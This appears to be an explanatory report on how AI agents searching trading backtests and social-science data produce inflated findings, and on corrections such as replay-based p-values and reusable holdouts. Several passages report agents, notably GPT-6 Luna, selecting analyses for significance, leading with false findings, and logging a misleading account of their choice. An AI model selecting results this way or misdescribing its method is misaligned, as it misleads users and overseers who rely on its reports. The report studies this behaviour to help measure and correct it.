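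The refusals would have helped our user. Without the bar, the median winner's Sharpe ratio in the holdout was −0.22 for GPT-4.1 on stocks, 0.38 for Claude Sonnet 5 on stocks and −0.13 for GPT-4.1 on funds. The S&P 500 fund had ratios of 0.67 and 0.85 over the same years, so she would have done better to keep her index fund. The exception was the extra test with company accounts, where the median winner reached 0.77.

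The rule rejected the best strategy from almost every search, which is surprising because its threshold is only the average best score that luck produces. If 100 independent strategies all had a true ratio of zero, the best would pass in about 43% of searches. Only one in 37 passed here, probably because most candidates lost money after trading costs. These losses lowered the candidates' scores and also raised the threshold by widening the spread of scores. In a market with lower trading costs, the same rule could approve far more worthless strategies.

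Gençay notes that in every search, the 95% interval for the chosen strategy's holdout Sharpe ratio included zero, so no holdout result contradicted the refusals. But the intervals typically extend about 0.9 in each direction, so even a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 would have only about an even chance of an interval entirely above zero after four years. The one strategy that passed the bar had a holdout Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

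One version of the search stopped once the bar had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. All three runs of this version ended after 8 or 9 trials, cost about $0.10 each instead of $1.80, and also approved nothing. Stopping early saves money if there is nothing to find, but if one candidate in fifty were good, a search of eight trials would encounter one only 15% of the time, compared with 87% for a search of 100.

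The agents also explored less than their trial counts suggest. About 100 trials amounted to only 6 to 8 independent return streams by one measure, and 10 to 32 by another. Gençay concludes that a Sharpe ratio threshold based on the full trial count is conservative by 0.19 to 0.36. Some of that gap probably comes from correcting for overlap twice.

The evidence that agents exploit variance dilution is slight. When GPT-4.1 could see a bar that was able to fall, 69% of its candidates were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it saw only the raw results and 64% when it saw a bar that couldn't fall. Each figure is the median of three runs. The difference between 69% and 65% shrinks to one point or none under stricter and looser definitions of a near-duplicate. An agent could still cause dilution unintentionally by repeating itself.

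These results come from one author's system, with three to five runs per setting and models that are no longer the strongest. The agents mostly used daily prices and volumes, in markets where many professionals search the same data. Gençay never planted a strategy with a known true edge, so his experiments can't show how often the bar rejects a good strategy. In theory, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 would clear a bar of 1.13 about 39% of the time.

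### How many good strategies do such tests reject?

Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, measured this by planting real signals among noise. Each simulated search had 40 candidates with 322 days of returns, and five had a genuine edge. One rule always adopted the highest scorer. The other, an admission gate, adopted the highest scorer among candidates that passed four tests, or nothing if none passed. The strictest test required a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95. Another required a profit in at least three of four sub-periods, and a third required a profit after removing the five best days. The fourth, a minimum sample size, made no difference.

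The true annual Sharpe ratios below follow from the size of the planted edge. Each row covers 400 simulated searches.

| True Sharpe ratio of the five good candidates | Highest scorer is a good one | Gate adopts any candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 1.3 | 76% | 4.7% |
| 2.5 | 99% | 60% |
| 5.1 | 100% | 100% |

When the true ratio was 1.3, the highest-scoring strategy was good in three searches out of four, and the gate rejected nearly all of these good strategies. But none of the roughly 19 strategies it adopted were false, compared with 24% of the highest scorers.

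Any strict rule adopts fewer false strategies because it adopts fewer strategies. Zheng therefore added a control that randomly accepted the highest scorer as often as the gate accepted a strategy. On average, the control's adoptions are false as often as the highest scorers are. A gate no better than this control would have had only about a 0.5% chance of getting 19 out of 19 right, so the gate did pick out better candidates. For the weakest signals, it adopted only about seven strategies and 40% of them were false, results that don't support Zheng's claim that the gate eliminates false discoveries.

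Zheng concludes that gates have drawbacks but no benefit once the good signals have an expected t-ratio above about 2.5. This is hard to apply because users see only the observed t-ratio, which the search inflates. The conclusion also depends on one candidate in eight being good. Zheng's simulations always included five good candidates, so they never tested the case where none are good, which Gençay's agents may have faced. In that case, adopting the highest scorer is always a mistake, and a gate is most useful.

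An error in an early version of the experiment may matter more in practice. Zheng first applied the tests to each strategy's total return instead of its return above the market's. In simulations based on real funds, the market's daily swings were about three times as large as the strategies' own and hid their edge. The gate rejected every good strategy, even those with a t-ratio of 4. After Zheng subtracted the market return, it accepted 98% of them. Someone who saw only the faulty version's results could have thought it was correctly rejecting poor strategies. Gençay's bar also uses total returns, so it could reject a strategy that holds the whole market and reliably adds a little to its return.

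### Published trading agents over two decades

Other agents read prices and news and decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a stock, instead of searching for a rule. For these agents, the selection happens when researchers choose which stocks and months to report. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, re-tested two of these systems, FinMem and FinAgent. The original evaluations had each covered about six months and five or six stocks.

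FinMem's developers reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. When Li and colleagues re-ran the system over the same months, they got 0.93 with one OpenAI model and 0.40 with another. Even the reported figure was weak evidence, because 2.68 is less than two standard errors above zero for a six-month record, even without adjusting for the choice of stocks and dates.

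Li and colleagues then tested both systems on data from 2004 to 2024, using stocks that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including companies that later left the market. When they picked stocks at random, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Both systems also trailed buying and holding when the researchers chose stocks with strong recent returns or low volatility. Neither had a statistically significant return beyond what its market exposure explained. The systems were too cautious when markets rose and lost heavily when they fell, and FinMem had large trading costs.

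Li and colleagues did not correct for the number of trials, and had little need to, because they tested two systems that others had already built, mostly on stocks and years that the developers had not reported. A trial count was missing for the developers' original choices. The models' training data probably covered what later happened to many of these companies, which should have helped the agents, but they still did worse than buying and holding. The result applies to two designs running on OpenAI's older GPT-4o models and doesn't rule out that newer agents do better.

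### Agent discoveries that held up on new data

The most encouraging results come from *Report2Alpha-Bench*, the study with the accidental leak. Each agent started from a broker's research report and spent seven rounds writing and testing factors (programs that score every stock each day). The agents saw results only from 2022–2023. A fixed rule then combined into a pool the factors that had a Sharpe ratio of at least 3 in those years and overlapped little with one another. Zhang and colleagues tested the pools on data from 2024–2025.

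Of 28 pools, 19 had a Sharpe ratio above 2 in the test years. Luck can't plausibly explain this, since a worthless pool would have had about a 0.3% chance. The table shows how the 20 best-scoring factors from each run held up on average:

| Model | Average Sharpe ratio 2022–2023 | Average Sharpe ratio 2024–2025 | Fall | Pools that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.93 | 3.24 | 18% | 7 of 7 |
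| GPT-6.1 Terra | 3.83 | 2.78 | 27% | 5 of 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.73 | 2.29 | 39% | 4 of 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 3.67 | 2.03 | 45% | 3 of 7 |

The models performed almost identically on the data they had searched, so a user could not have told from their backtests which to trust. The two models whose factors lasted best had proposed more varied ideas in each round, while the others had made more small adjustments to factors that already scored well.

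The highest scorer from each run also did fairly well, passing in 18 of 28 cases. A high past score was a useful guide here because many of the candidates were good.

Zhang and colleagues did not use a formula to correct for their 3,897 candidates, but their entry threshold of 3 gave much of the same protection against lucky scores. With about 140 independent worthless candidates per run and 1.7 years of data, the best score from luck alone would average about 2.0, far below the threshold.

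These Sharpe ratios aren't comparable with our user's 1.5. They exclude trading costs, although the portfolios rebalance daily, and they measure returns after removing the effects of the market, industries and common investment styles. The models may also have read about 2024–2025 in training. Zhang and colleagues chose the seven reports partly by how well earlier agents had done with them, and those agents had received feedback from 2024. Any of this could help explain why these agents succeeded where Gençay's failed, but better models, a less heavily searched market, or richer data, which included minute-by-minute prices and order books, could too.

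In *AQuA*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a success on US stocks. Their agent repeatedly redesigned a neural network that predicts each stock's return over the next half hour. The network trained on data from 2010–2019, and the agent saw scores only from the end of that period. On 2021–2025 data, the resulting strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.50, or about 2.0 in a stricter test that set every parameter using only earlier data. The strategy made money in all five years.

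Guo and colleagues rely on the reserved years instead of correcting for the number of designs the agent tried. That is sound if nobody used those years to make choices, but they admit this depends on the operator's discipline. They also report two adjustments to the trading rule that raised the Sharpe ratio on the reserved years to 2.15 and then 2.50, so they scored more than one version there. Even so, selection is unlikely to explain the Sharpe ratio of 2.0, because it would take about 140,000 independent trials of worthless strategies for the expected best result over five years to be that high.

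Leakage and trading costs are more serious concerns. A subtle leak would also raise the score in the reserved years, and Guo and colleagues had already found one in their own work, a volume measure that used the whole day's trading. The backtest assumes trading costs of 0.02%, and the strategy trades so often within the day that a small error in that figure could erase much of the profit. Nobody has yet traded the strategy with real money.

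A second AQuA agent searched for signals in cryptocurrency prices. The correlation between its combined signal and later returns rose to about 0.19, but only on the data that guided the search. Luck alone would also have raised the correlation on that data, so this result is much weaker evidence than the one on stocks.

Other developers disagree about what counts as a fair test. *AutoScientist-Quant* (2026) leaves a well-known rival system out of its comparison because that system selects its signals on the same period for which it reports results. *AgonAlpha* (2026) submits its agent's signals to WorldQuant BRAIN, a commercial platform that grades them on its own data for 2019–2023. Grading on an outside platform prevents developers from adjusting the simulator or the costs in their favour. But it doesn't correct for the number of submissions, so anyone who submits many signals and keeps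 those with top grades is still selecting on 2019–2023.

*Can AI Do Financial Research?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for trials most thoroughly. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 280 formulas built from company accounts, in seven rounds, and the researchers tested them on US stock returns from 1963 to 2024. Of these, 159 had a t-ratio above 1.96 in the predicted direction, compared with about seven expected by luck. After the researchers removed formulas that added nothing to the others, 38 remained.

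Liu and colleagues corrected for all 365 signals they had tested, including simple ratios generated without the model. Of the 38 formulas, 24 passed the Bonferroni correction. Only eight still earned a significant return after adjusting for five standard factors, and only nine of the 34 that the researchers could test added anything to the most similar published predictors. The researchers conclude that about six to nine formulas survive the strictest tests.

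The count of 365 is accurate, but it leaves out the trials behind the decades of finance papers Claude had learned from, many of them based on the same stock returns. Nobody can count those trials. The agent also saw the results of each round before proposing the next. The formula that did best across all the tests came from the last round and combined two types of formula that had already scored well. Combining them can add more luck than counting it as one extra trial suggests. Liu and colleagues had no holdout, so they treat the years after 2010 as the nearest substitute. In that period, 16 of the 38 were significant, but the agent's feedback had included those years.

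The highest Sharpe ratio among the 38 was 0.54. A signal like that can be convincing over six decades, but it would almost never reach 1.5 in a five-year backtest. An agent following our user's instruction would have rejected it and kept searching.

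## How does the wording of a request change what a data-analysis agent reports?

A user who asks for a Sharpe ratio above 1.5 gives the agent an explicit target. People who want data analysed often ask only for the most interesting or compelling result, and agents tend to treat this as a request for a p-value below 0.05. When there is no effect, a test fixed in advance gives a p-value that low only 5% of the time.

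### Compelling findings in data with no effects

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 experiments on an imaginary programme meant to help people find work. Each had 2,000 participants, half of them assigned to the programme at random. The data covered nine outcomes, such as employment, debt and psychological distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome.

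According to the prompt, the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study" and the agent could explore the data as it saw fit. A codebook fixed the type of regression, but the agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the group of participants and the control variables. Its instructions also included explaining its choice and discussing how exploratory the finding was, so the pressure to produce a compelling result was mild.

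GPT-6 Luna opened 98% of its reports with a significant result, GPT-6.1 Sol 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 54%. For comparison, if the nine outcomes at two dates were independent, at least one of the 18 tests would be significant 60% of the time. Reaching Luna's 98% would take about 76 independent tests, and an agent can easily run that many by also looking at subgroups.

Luna did the same with real data. Gunsilius and colleagues took three published studies, on workplace wellness, mothers' employment and ethical shopping, and either reshuffled who had received the treatment or invented a treatment that nobody had received. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 such data sets.

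The experiment had no comparison group with a neutral prompt, so we can't tell how much the word "compelling" contributed to the rates. An agent asked only to summarise the data might also have led with its most significant result.

### Correcting a p-value by replaying the agent

Nobody can list every analysis an agent might have chosen if the data had come out differently. The correction by Gunsilius and colleagues instead replays the agent on subsamples of the data to measure how strongly its choice depended on the p-value:

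1. The agent analyses the full data, reports a p-value u and saves the code for its chosen analysis.
2. The researcher draws random subsamples of the data and runs the saved code on each. Subsamples with a p-value of u or lower go into a favourable group, and the rest into an unfavourable group.
3. A fresh copy of the agent receives the original prompt and one subsample, with no memory of the first run, and does its own analysis. The researcher repeats this many times in both groups.
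4. Each copy describes the model and hypothesis it chose, then compares them with the original description and decides whether they match.
5. The researcher calculates the share of matches in the favourable group, a₁, and in the unfavourable group, a₀.

If there is no effect, an analysis fixed in advance gives a p-value of u or lower with probability u. The agent's overall chance of choosing this analysis is therefore u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀. Dividing a₁ by that chance gives the selection multiplier, and Bayes' rule gives the corrected p-value:

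corrected p = u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

An agent that chooses the analysis equally often in both groups has a multiplier of 1, so its p-value stays the same. In the simulations with no effects, Luna's median multiplier was 19, which turns a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. The correction cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5%.

The subsamples have to look like ordinary data. In early tests, agents spent time trying to reconcile the number of rows with the different number in the documentation, so Gunsilius and colleagues changed the documentation to match each subsample.

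### An immigration brief, from p = 0.0123 to 0.0299

One application used surveys of 154,921 people in 46 countries. The prompt came from a fictional researcher whose team worked with pro-immigration groups. She wanted a brief on whether immigration erodes public support for the welfare state, and asked Luna to try a few reasonable approaches and lead with the most compelling finding.

Luna ran the same regression on six questions about the government's responsibilities and chose the one on supporting the unemployed because, according to its log, "it has the clearest negative estimate". Where immigrants' share of the population was 10 percentage points higher, support was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale, with a p-value of 0.0123.

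Gunsilius and colleagues then replayed Luna on 1,000 subsamples of 16 countries each. It chose the original analysis in 79 of the 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of the 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). Its overall chance of choosing it was therefore

0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4% = 6.5%

Dividing 15.8% by this chance gives a multiplier of 2.42, which raises 0.0123 to about 0.030 (the published figure is 0.0299). The upper confidence bound is also below 0.05, so the finding remains significant.

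A Bonferroni correction for the six questions would have raised the p-value to 0.074, so the finding would not have been statistically significant. Multiplying by six would be appropriate if the questions hardly overlapped and the agent reported a p-value this low whenever any of them produced one. Luna often chose something other than the original analysis, even when that analysis looked good.

To check the method, Gunsilius and colleagues also gave Luna a fixed menu of 108 regressions on these data and told it exactly how to choose. Three different instructions led to the same regression on the full data, with a p-value of 0.026. A computer then applied each instruction to 20,000 subsamples to find the exact correction.

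| Instruction | Chosen when favourable | Chosen when unfavourable | Corrected p | Exact p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always report this regression | 100% | 100% | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative result | 16% | 12% | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report this regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative result | 99% | 4.5% | 0.366 | 0.350 |

Under the third instruction the result was almost worthless as evidence, but a reader who saw only the regression and its p-value couldn't have told this case from the others. Under the second instruction, which sounds just as biased, the result needed only a small correction. The agent seldom chose this regression even when it looked good, because another on the menu usually looked even better.

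### An agent that kept to one specification

The other application was a famous study in which the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in 1992, with those in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which did not. The prompt asked the agent for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify.

Luna found that the higher minimum wage had increased employment by about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. It chose this analysis in 12.6% of favourable replays and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. Correcting for this difference raised the p-value to 0.043, with an upper bound of 0.052. The corrected p-value was 0.051 for GPT-6.1 Terra and 0.053 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

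Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification in about 90% of replays, whether or not that specification looked favourable. Its multiplier was 1.00 and its p-value stayed at 0.041. It declined to lead with the most compelling result in 97% of replays, and in one log it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Luna declined in 3 of 3,000 replays, and Sol in none.

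Sonnet had still looked at about 30 results. A correction based on the number of trials, such as Bonferroni, would have raised its p-value to 1. The replay correction leaves the p-value unchanged because seeing those results hardly affected which specification Sonnet chose. This is right if Sonnet's preference came from general good practice. But it could also have come from Card and Krueger's published study, which Sonnet mentioned in 19% of replays. Card and Krueger had seen the data when they wrote it, and replaying the agent doesn't remove what it learned in training. When Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data, Sonnet still chose the same specification in about 77% of replays in both groups.

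The same model led with a false finding in 74% of the simulated experiments. The tasks may explain the difference. The minimum-wage question has one natural outcome, employment, and a standard method, so an agent that rejects the most significant result has something else to report. The simulated experiments had nine outcomes and no stated hypothesis, so the agent had no obvious default. The model may also have found it easier to recognise bad practice in an explicit request for the most statistically compelling result than in a request for one compelling, defensible finding.

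### What the correction assumes and costs

The replay correction is valid in large samples, under these assumptions:

- The user fixed the prompt in advance.
- The p-value would have been valid if the agent had fixed the analysis in advance.
- The data consist of independent units, such as people, restaurants or whole countries.
- The agent's code and descriptions are accurate, and it judges the matches correctly.
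- The agent has a reasonable chance of choosing the same analysis again.
- The multiplier from the small subsamples is at least as large as the one for the full data.

The last assumption is hard to check. In the immigration case, Luna chose the original analysis in 13 of 20 reruns on all 46 countries, but even in the favourable replays on 16 countries, it did so only 16% of the time. Some of that difference is expected, since the full data made this analysis look best. But the difference also suggests that the agent may choose differently when it has less data, and more replays can't correct for that.

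Gunsilius and colleagues require independent units, which rules out our user's backtests. They exclude time series, in which one observation can depend on the last. Subsamples would also be a poor guide to a search over five years of data, because a tenth of the record is only six months.

An open-ended request makes the agent less likely to choose the same analysis twice. In 19 of Luna's 99 usable simulated experiments, no replay matched the original. In those cases, the method gives no estimate and treats the finding as not significant, which helps keep the false-finding rate low.

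Rerunning the agent takes the most time. Gunsilius and colleagues used 640 replays for each simulated experiment, 1,000 for the immigration brief and about 3,000 for the restaurants. They limited the time needed by running the saved code first, since choosing an analysis took an agent up to 157,000 times as long as running the chosen code.

The correction also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, Luna's finding survived the correction in 49.5% of experiments, each with 240 replays. A test of employment at 12 months, chosen in advance, detected the effect in 79%. A user who already knows which outcome matters would therefore do better to specify the analysis in her request, which also avoids the replays.

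### Why the agents' own corrections fall short

The agents often corrected for multiple testing without being asked. The table covers their reports on the simulated experiments that had no effects. Columns two to four include only reports that led with a significant result. The last column shows the share of all reports that led with a significant result and gave no concrete reason in the opening to doubt it.

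| Agent | Tests counted (median) | Applied a correction | Corrected p-value in the opening | False finding, no concrete reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90 | 58% | 7% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 312 | 100% | 25% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 342 | 100% | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 378 | 96% | 10% | 19% |

The two Claude models do much better in the last column than in their rates of significant findings. More than half of their significant reports said in the opening paragraph that the finding failed a correction or could be due to chance. Anyone who read the opening would see that warning, but it would be lost if software collected only the p-values, because none of the agents ever returned the corrected value as its main result.

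A correction may be invalid even if the agent applies it and reports it prominently. Bonferroni and Holm corrections require a list of tests fixed before anyone sees the data, including those the agent would have run if the data had looked different. The agents counted only the tests they had run. In the restaurant study, Sol counted 26 and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In replays on subsamples, it counted between 6 and 194 tests, and in at least a quarter of the replays it chose an analysis outside the original 26. The original list was therefore too short for a valid correction, but correcting for it still eliminated a finding whose p-value was 0.053 under the replay correction.

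An agent that corrects inconsistently also misses real effects. In 49 simulated experiments with a real effect on employment, Sol reported the same analysis each time. In 40 of the experiments it corrected for 18 tests, and in the other nine it made no correction. Sol reported 30 of the 49 findings as significant. With a correction calculated from Sol's behaviour on new data without effects, 39 were significant, including the same 30.

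### Stated beliefs, personas and instructions to find support

Human analysts' opinions can influence their results. In one project, 73 research teams used the same data to estimate how immigration affects support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive and correlated with the teams' own views on immigration. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, later gave this task to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and to Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent ran 20 times with each of three prompts. The first prompt was neutral. The second opened by describing the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The third told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fit that hypothesis.

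Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 neutral runs, 5 of 20 runs with the stated belief and 18 of 20 runs with the instruction to select. For Codex, the figures were 3, 4 and 5. The estimates changed far less than Claude Code's conclusions. With the instruction to select, the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, which is within the margin of error.

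Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in interpretation, not estimation. But their figures cover all the estimates in each run, and an agent can change which estimate it emphasises without changing the estimates themselves. If it ran the same 50 regressions under two wordings of a request and emphasised a different one each time, the trial ledger would be the same.

They also argue that Claude Code reached its new verdicts by leaving out decision rules, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Their counts fit better with Claude Code no longer applying its rules, since the number of conclusions that quoted one fell from 10 to 2. The number of plans without an explicit rule rose only from 9 to 12 of 20. At least 10 of those 12 runs found support, but so did at least six of the eight runs with a rule.

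Personas had a large effect on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave agents running it pro- or anti-immigration personas. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agent reported a significant result in line with its persona. In the immigration brief, Luna still selected for significance, but the client's politics made little difference. It chose the same negative finding in 13 of 20 runs for the pro-immigration team and 11 of 20 for an anti-immigration one.

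Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. One had to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other that there was no correlation. Both succeeded using defensible methods, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855 respectively. The results conflict less than the p-values suggest. For every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, the first agent estimated a fall of 0.045 points on the depression scale. The second agent's 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. An agent asked to show no effect can often get a nonsignificant result by choosing a less precise analysis.

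Other tests found little effect of wording. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 re-analysed published studies after reading the full papers. Its average estimate was close to the original in 24% of studies with a neutral prompt, 24% when the model was told to expect the claim to hold up, and 28% when it was told to be a sceptical reviewer.

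Asher and colleagues tested two coding agents in February 2026 on four published political science data sets that showed little or no effect. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents refused direct requests for significant results on the grounds that this was scientific misconduct. But they searched for such results when the prompt described the search as a way of reporting uncertainty. The estimates grew most where the research design left the most choices open.

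That last result may explain much of the disagreement between studies. An agent that has read the full paper has few decisions left for a prompt to influence. The agents with nine outcomes and any number of subgroups had the most freedom, and they produced the most false findings. The model also matters, since Codex barely responded to an instruction that changed most of Claude Code's verdicts.

### Reporting results the agent can't change

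Balani and Panda removed the search by giving a language model a finished table of statistics only to interpret. The tables described a clear effect, an apparent effect that response length explained, a well-powered study with no effect, and a study too small to settle the question. They tested each table 30 times with each of four instructions. A second language model, which had the correct interpretation, judged the answers. The results table shows how often it marked the conclusion as wrong.

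| Instruction | Clear effect | Explained by response length | No effect, large study | Study too small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describe neutrally | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Be completely honest | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Search for any sign of significance | 3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Look only for flaws | 97% | 0% | 7% | 70% |

When told to search for significance, the model never reported an effect in the large study that had none. Its errors on the small study were mostly in the opposite direction, calling the result a clean null when the study couldn't rule out an effect. By contrast, agents that could run their own tests had false-finding rates of 54% to 98%. Pressure for significance seems to work mainly by changing which analysis the agent chooses and much less by making it misstate a given result.

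The instruction to look only for flaws did more damage, because it led the model to dismiss a strong, consistent effect by citing the sample size or the similarity of results across tasks. A user who asks for harsh criticism to guard against overfitting could therefore reject a good result. Asking for honesty had no measurable benefit, since the model already made almost no errors with the neutral prompt.

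About two thirds of the wrong conclusions came from two combinations: looking for flaws in the clear effect and looking for significance in the small study. Most of the rest came from looking for flaws in the small study. Balani and Panda attribute nearly all the wrong conclusions to the first two combinations, which overstates their share.

### Selection and deliberate misreporting

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from the integrity to let only the evidence shape the conclusions. An agent that selects can be very capable. Two stronger models reviewed Luna's restaurant analyses and judged 99.5% of them methodologically sound. It is harder to tell whether such an agent lacks integrity, since it may select unintentionally.

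The two problems call for different checks. Rerunning an agent's code on the same data will expose a number that the agent invented or altered. But it will exactly reproduce a lucky result that the agent selected, so detecting selection requires new data or a replay. Gunsilius and colleagues took tests that Luna had chosen and ran them on thousands of new data sets with no effects. Between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, about what a valid test should give. The tests were sound, and the false findings came from choosing them after seeing the results.

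An agent can also report its numbers correctly but misdescribe how it chose them. While writing the immigration brief, Luna logged that trying the other questions was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then picked the question with the clearest negative estimate. The log entry could be a deliberate excuse or a plan that Luna didn't follow, and we can't tell which from the log. The replays measure the effect of the choice either way, but they rely on the agent to describe its final analysis accurately.

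## How often can a holdout be reused before it stops protecting?

A user who doubts her agent's result can check it on a holdout. If the strategy fails, she will probably ask for another strategy and check it on the same holdout. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, because each new strategy depends on what earlier checks revealed about the data. After enough checks, the holdout becomes part of the search. How soon that happens depends mainly on how much each check reveals.

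### Why the first look is safe

Suppose an agent trains one model, and an engineer then scores it on 5,000 labelled cases that the agent has never used. Those cases had no influence on the model, so they are as likely to understate its accuracy as to overstate it. If n is the number of cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error larger than ε in either direction:

chance of a larger error ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

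With 5,000 cases, the measured accuracy is within 1.9 percentage points of the true accuracy at 95% confidence.

If the agent hands over 50 models at once, the chance that at least one measurement is badly off is at most 50 times as high as for a single model. The Bonferroni correction uses the same reasoning. The margin needed grows slowly with the number of models, from 2.8 points for 50 models to 4.2 points for a million. This holds only if the agent fixed every model before seeing any result from the holdout.

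### How scores give away the labels

Contest sites such as Kaggle score each entry on hidden labels and show the score on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how to climb such a leaderboard without building a model. A contestant submits random yes-or-no guesses, keeps the ones that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. Each of the kept guesses agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

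With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 guesses, the vote would score about 61% on those labels but would be right only half the time on any others. The best single guess would score about 52.6%, so a correction for 1,001 independent trials would miss most of the inflation. An agent that combines 100 worthless trading signals into one strategy gets a high backtest score in the same way.

An analyst can overfit a holdout without any intent to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on the holdout, but its true accuracy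 was 50%. The holdout score was too high because the analyst had used the same holdout both to check each attribute, which looks like good practice, and to judge the finished classifier. Cross-validation, which rotates the data used for testing, would not have helped, because the same data would still have served both purposes.

### Counting what the agent could have learned

The damage that reuse can do depends on how many different sequences of answers the agent could have received. Suppose each check returns only yes or no. After k checks there are at most 2^k possible sequences, and if we fix the agent's random choices, each sequence leads it to propose one particular model. In principle, someone could list all of those models before looking at the holdout. An error margin wide enough to hold for every model on the list at once also covers the one the agent proposes.

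The table applies this argument to 50 models and 5,000 cases, at 95% confidence.

| How the agent gets feedback | Margin that covers all 50 models |
| --- | --- |
| None until it has fixed all 50 models | 2.8 points |
| A yes or no after each model | 6.2 points |
| A full score after each model, each from a separate batch of 100 cases | 19.5 points |
| A full score after each model, always from all 5,000 cases | 20.5 points |

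A full score on 5,000 cases can take 5,001 values, so it can carry about twelve times as much information as a yes or no. By this argument, scoring every model on all of them is not guaranteed to work better than scoring each one on a small fresh batch.

These margins are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors are much smaller. With 50 guesses, the voting attack would inflate a score by only about two points.

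### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout, in which the analyst never sees the holdout and has to send every question through a program:

1. The analyst submits a candidate, and the program scores it on both the training data and the holdout.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, the program returns the training score. The analyst could have calculated that score herself, so she learns only that the two are close.
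3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. This technique comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect an answer. If no record affects the answers much, the analyst can't use those answers to fit her next candidate to particular records. The same researchers introduced the approach in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

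On the random data, Thresholdout estimated the classifier's accuracy to within the threshold. When 20 of the attributes predicted the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

*The Generic Holdout* summarises theory showing that a data set of n cases can support exponentially many queries in n if the analyst fixes them in advance, about n if she reuses the data naively, and about n² with the reusable holdout. The n² limit applies only to queries that use up the reusable holdout's budget. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, can answer exponentially many others because they reveal so little about the holdout data.

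But for 50 queries, a budget of seven and a margin of five points, the original theorem's guarantee requires about 36 million holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment than the proof requires, and say that the proof's values are not meant for direct use.

The basic form of Thresholdout also suits agents poorly. A neural network can score close to 100% on its own training data, so the gap between its training and holdout scores would exceed the threshold on almost every query and use up the budget. The winner of a backtest search has the same problem because selection has inflated its in-sample score. The theorem allows an estimate from other data to replace the training score, so an engineer could use a separate validation set and allow access to the holdout only through Thresholdout.

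### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, relies on the fact that a leaderboard needs to track only the best entry so far. If a new entry beats the previous best by a set margin, the leaderboard displays its score, rounded. Otherwise the display repeats the old score, and the contestant learns only that the entry wasn't clearly better.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so if each improvement must beat the previous best by at least one point, there can be at most about a hundred improvements, however many entries there are. This limits the number of possible feedback histories. With k entries and a holdout of n examples, the Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n. If full scores are reported instead, an attacker can produce an error that grows with the square root of k/n. Going from 50 entries to 5,000 multiplies the attacker's error by ten but raises the Ladder's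 bound by only about 30%.

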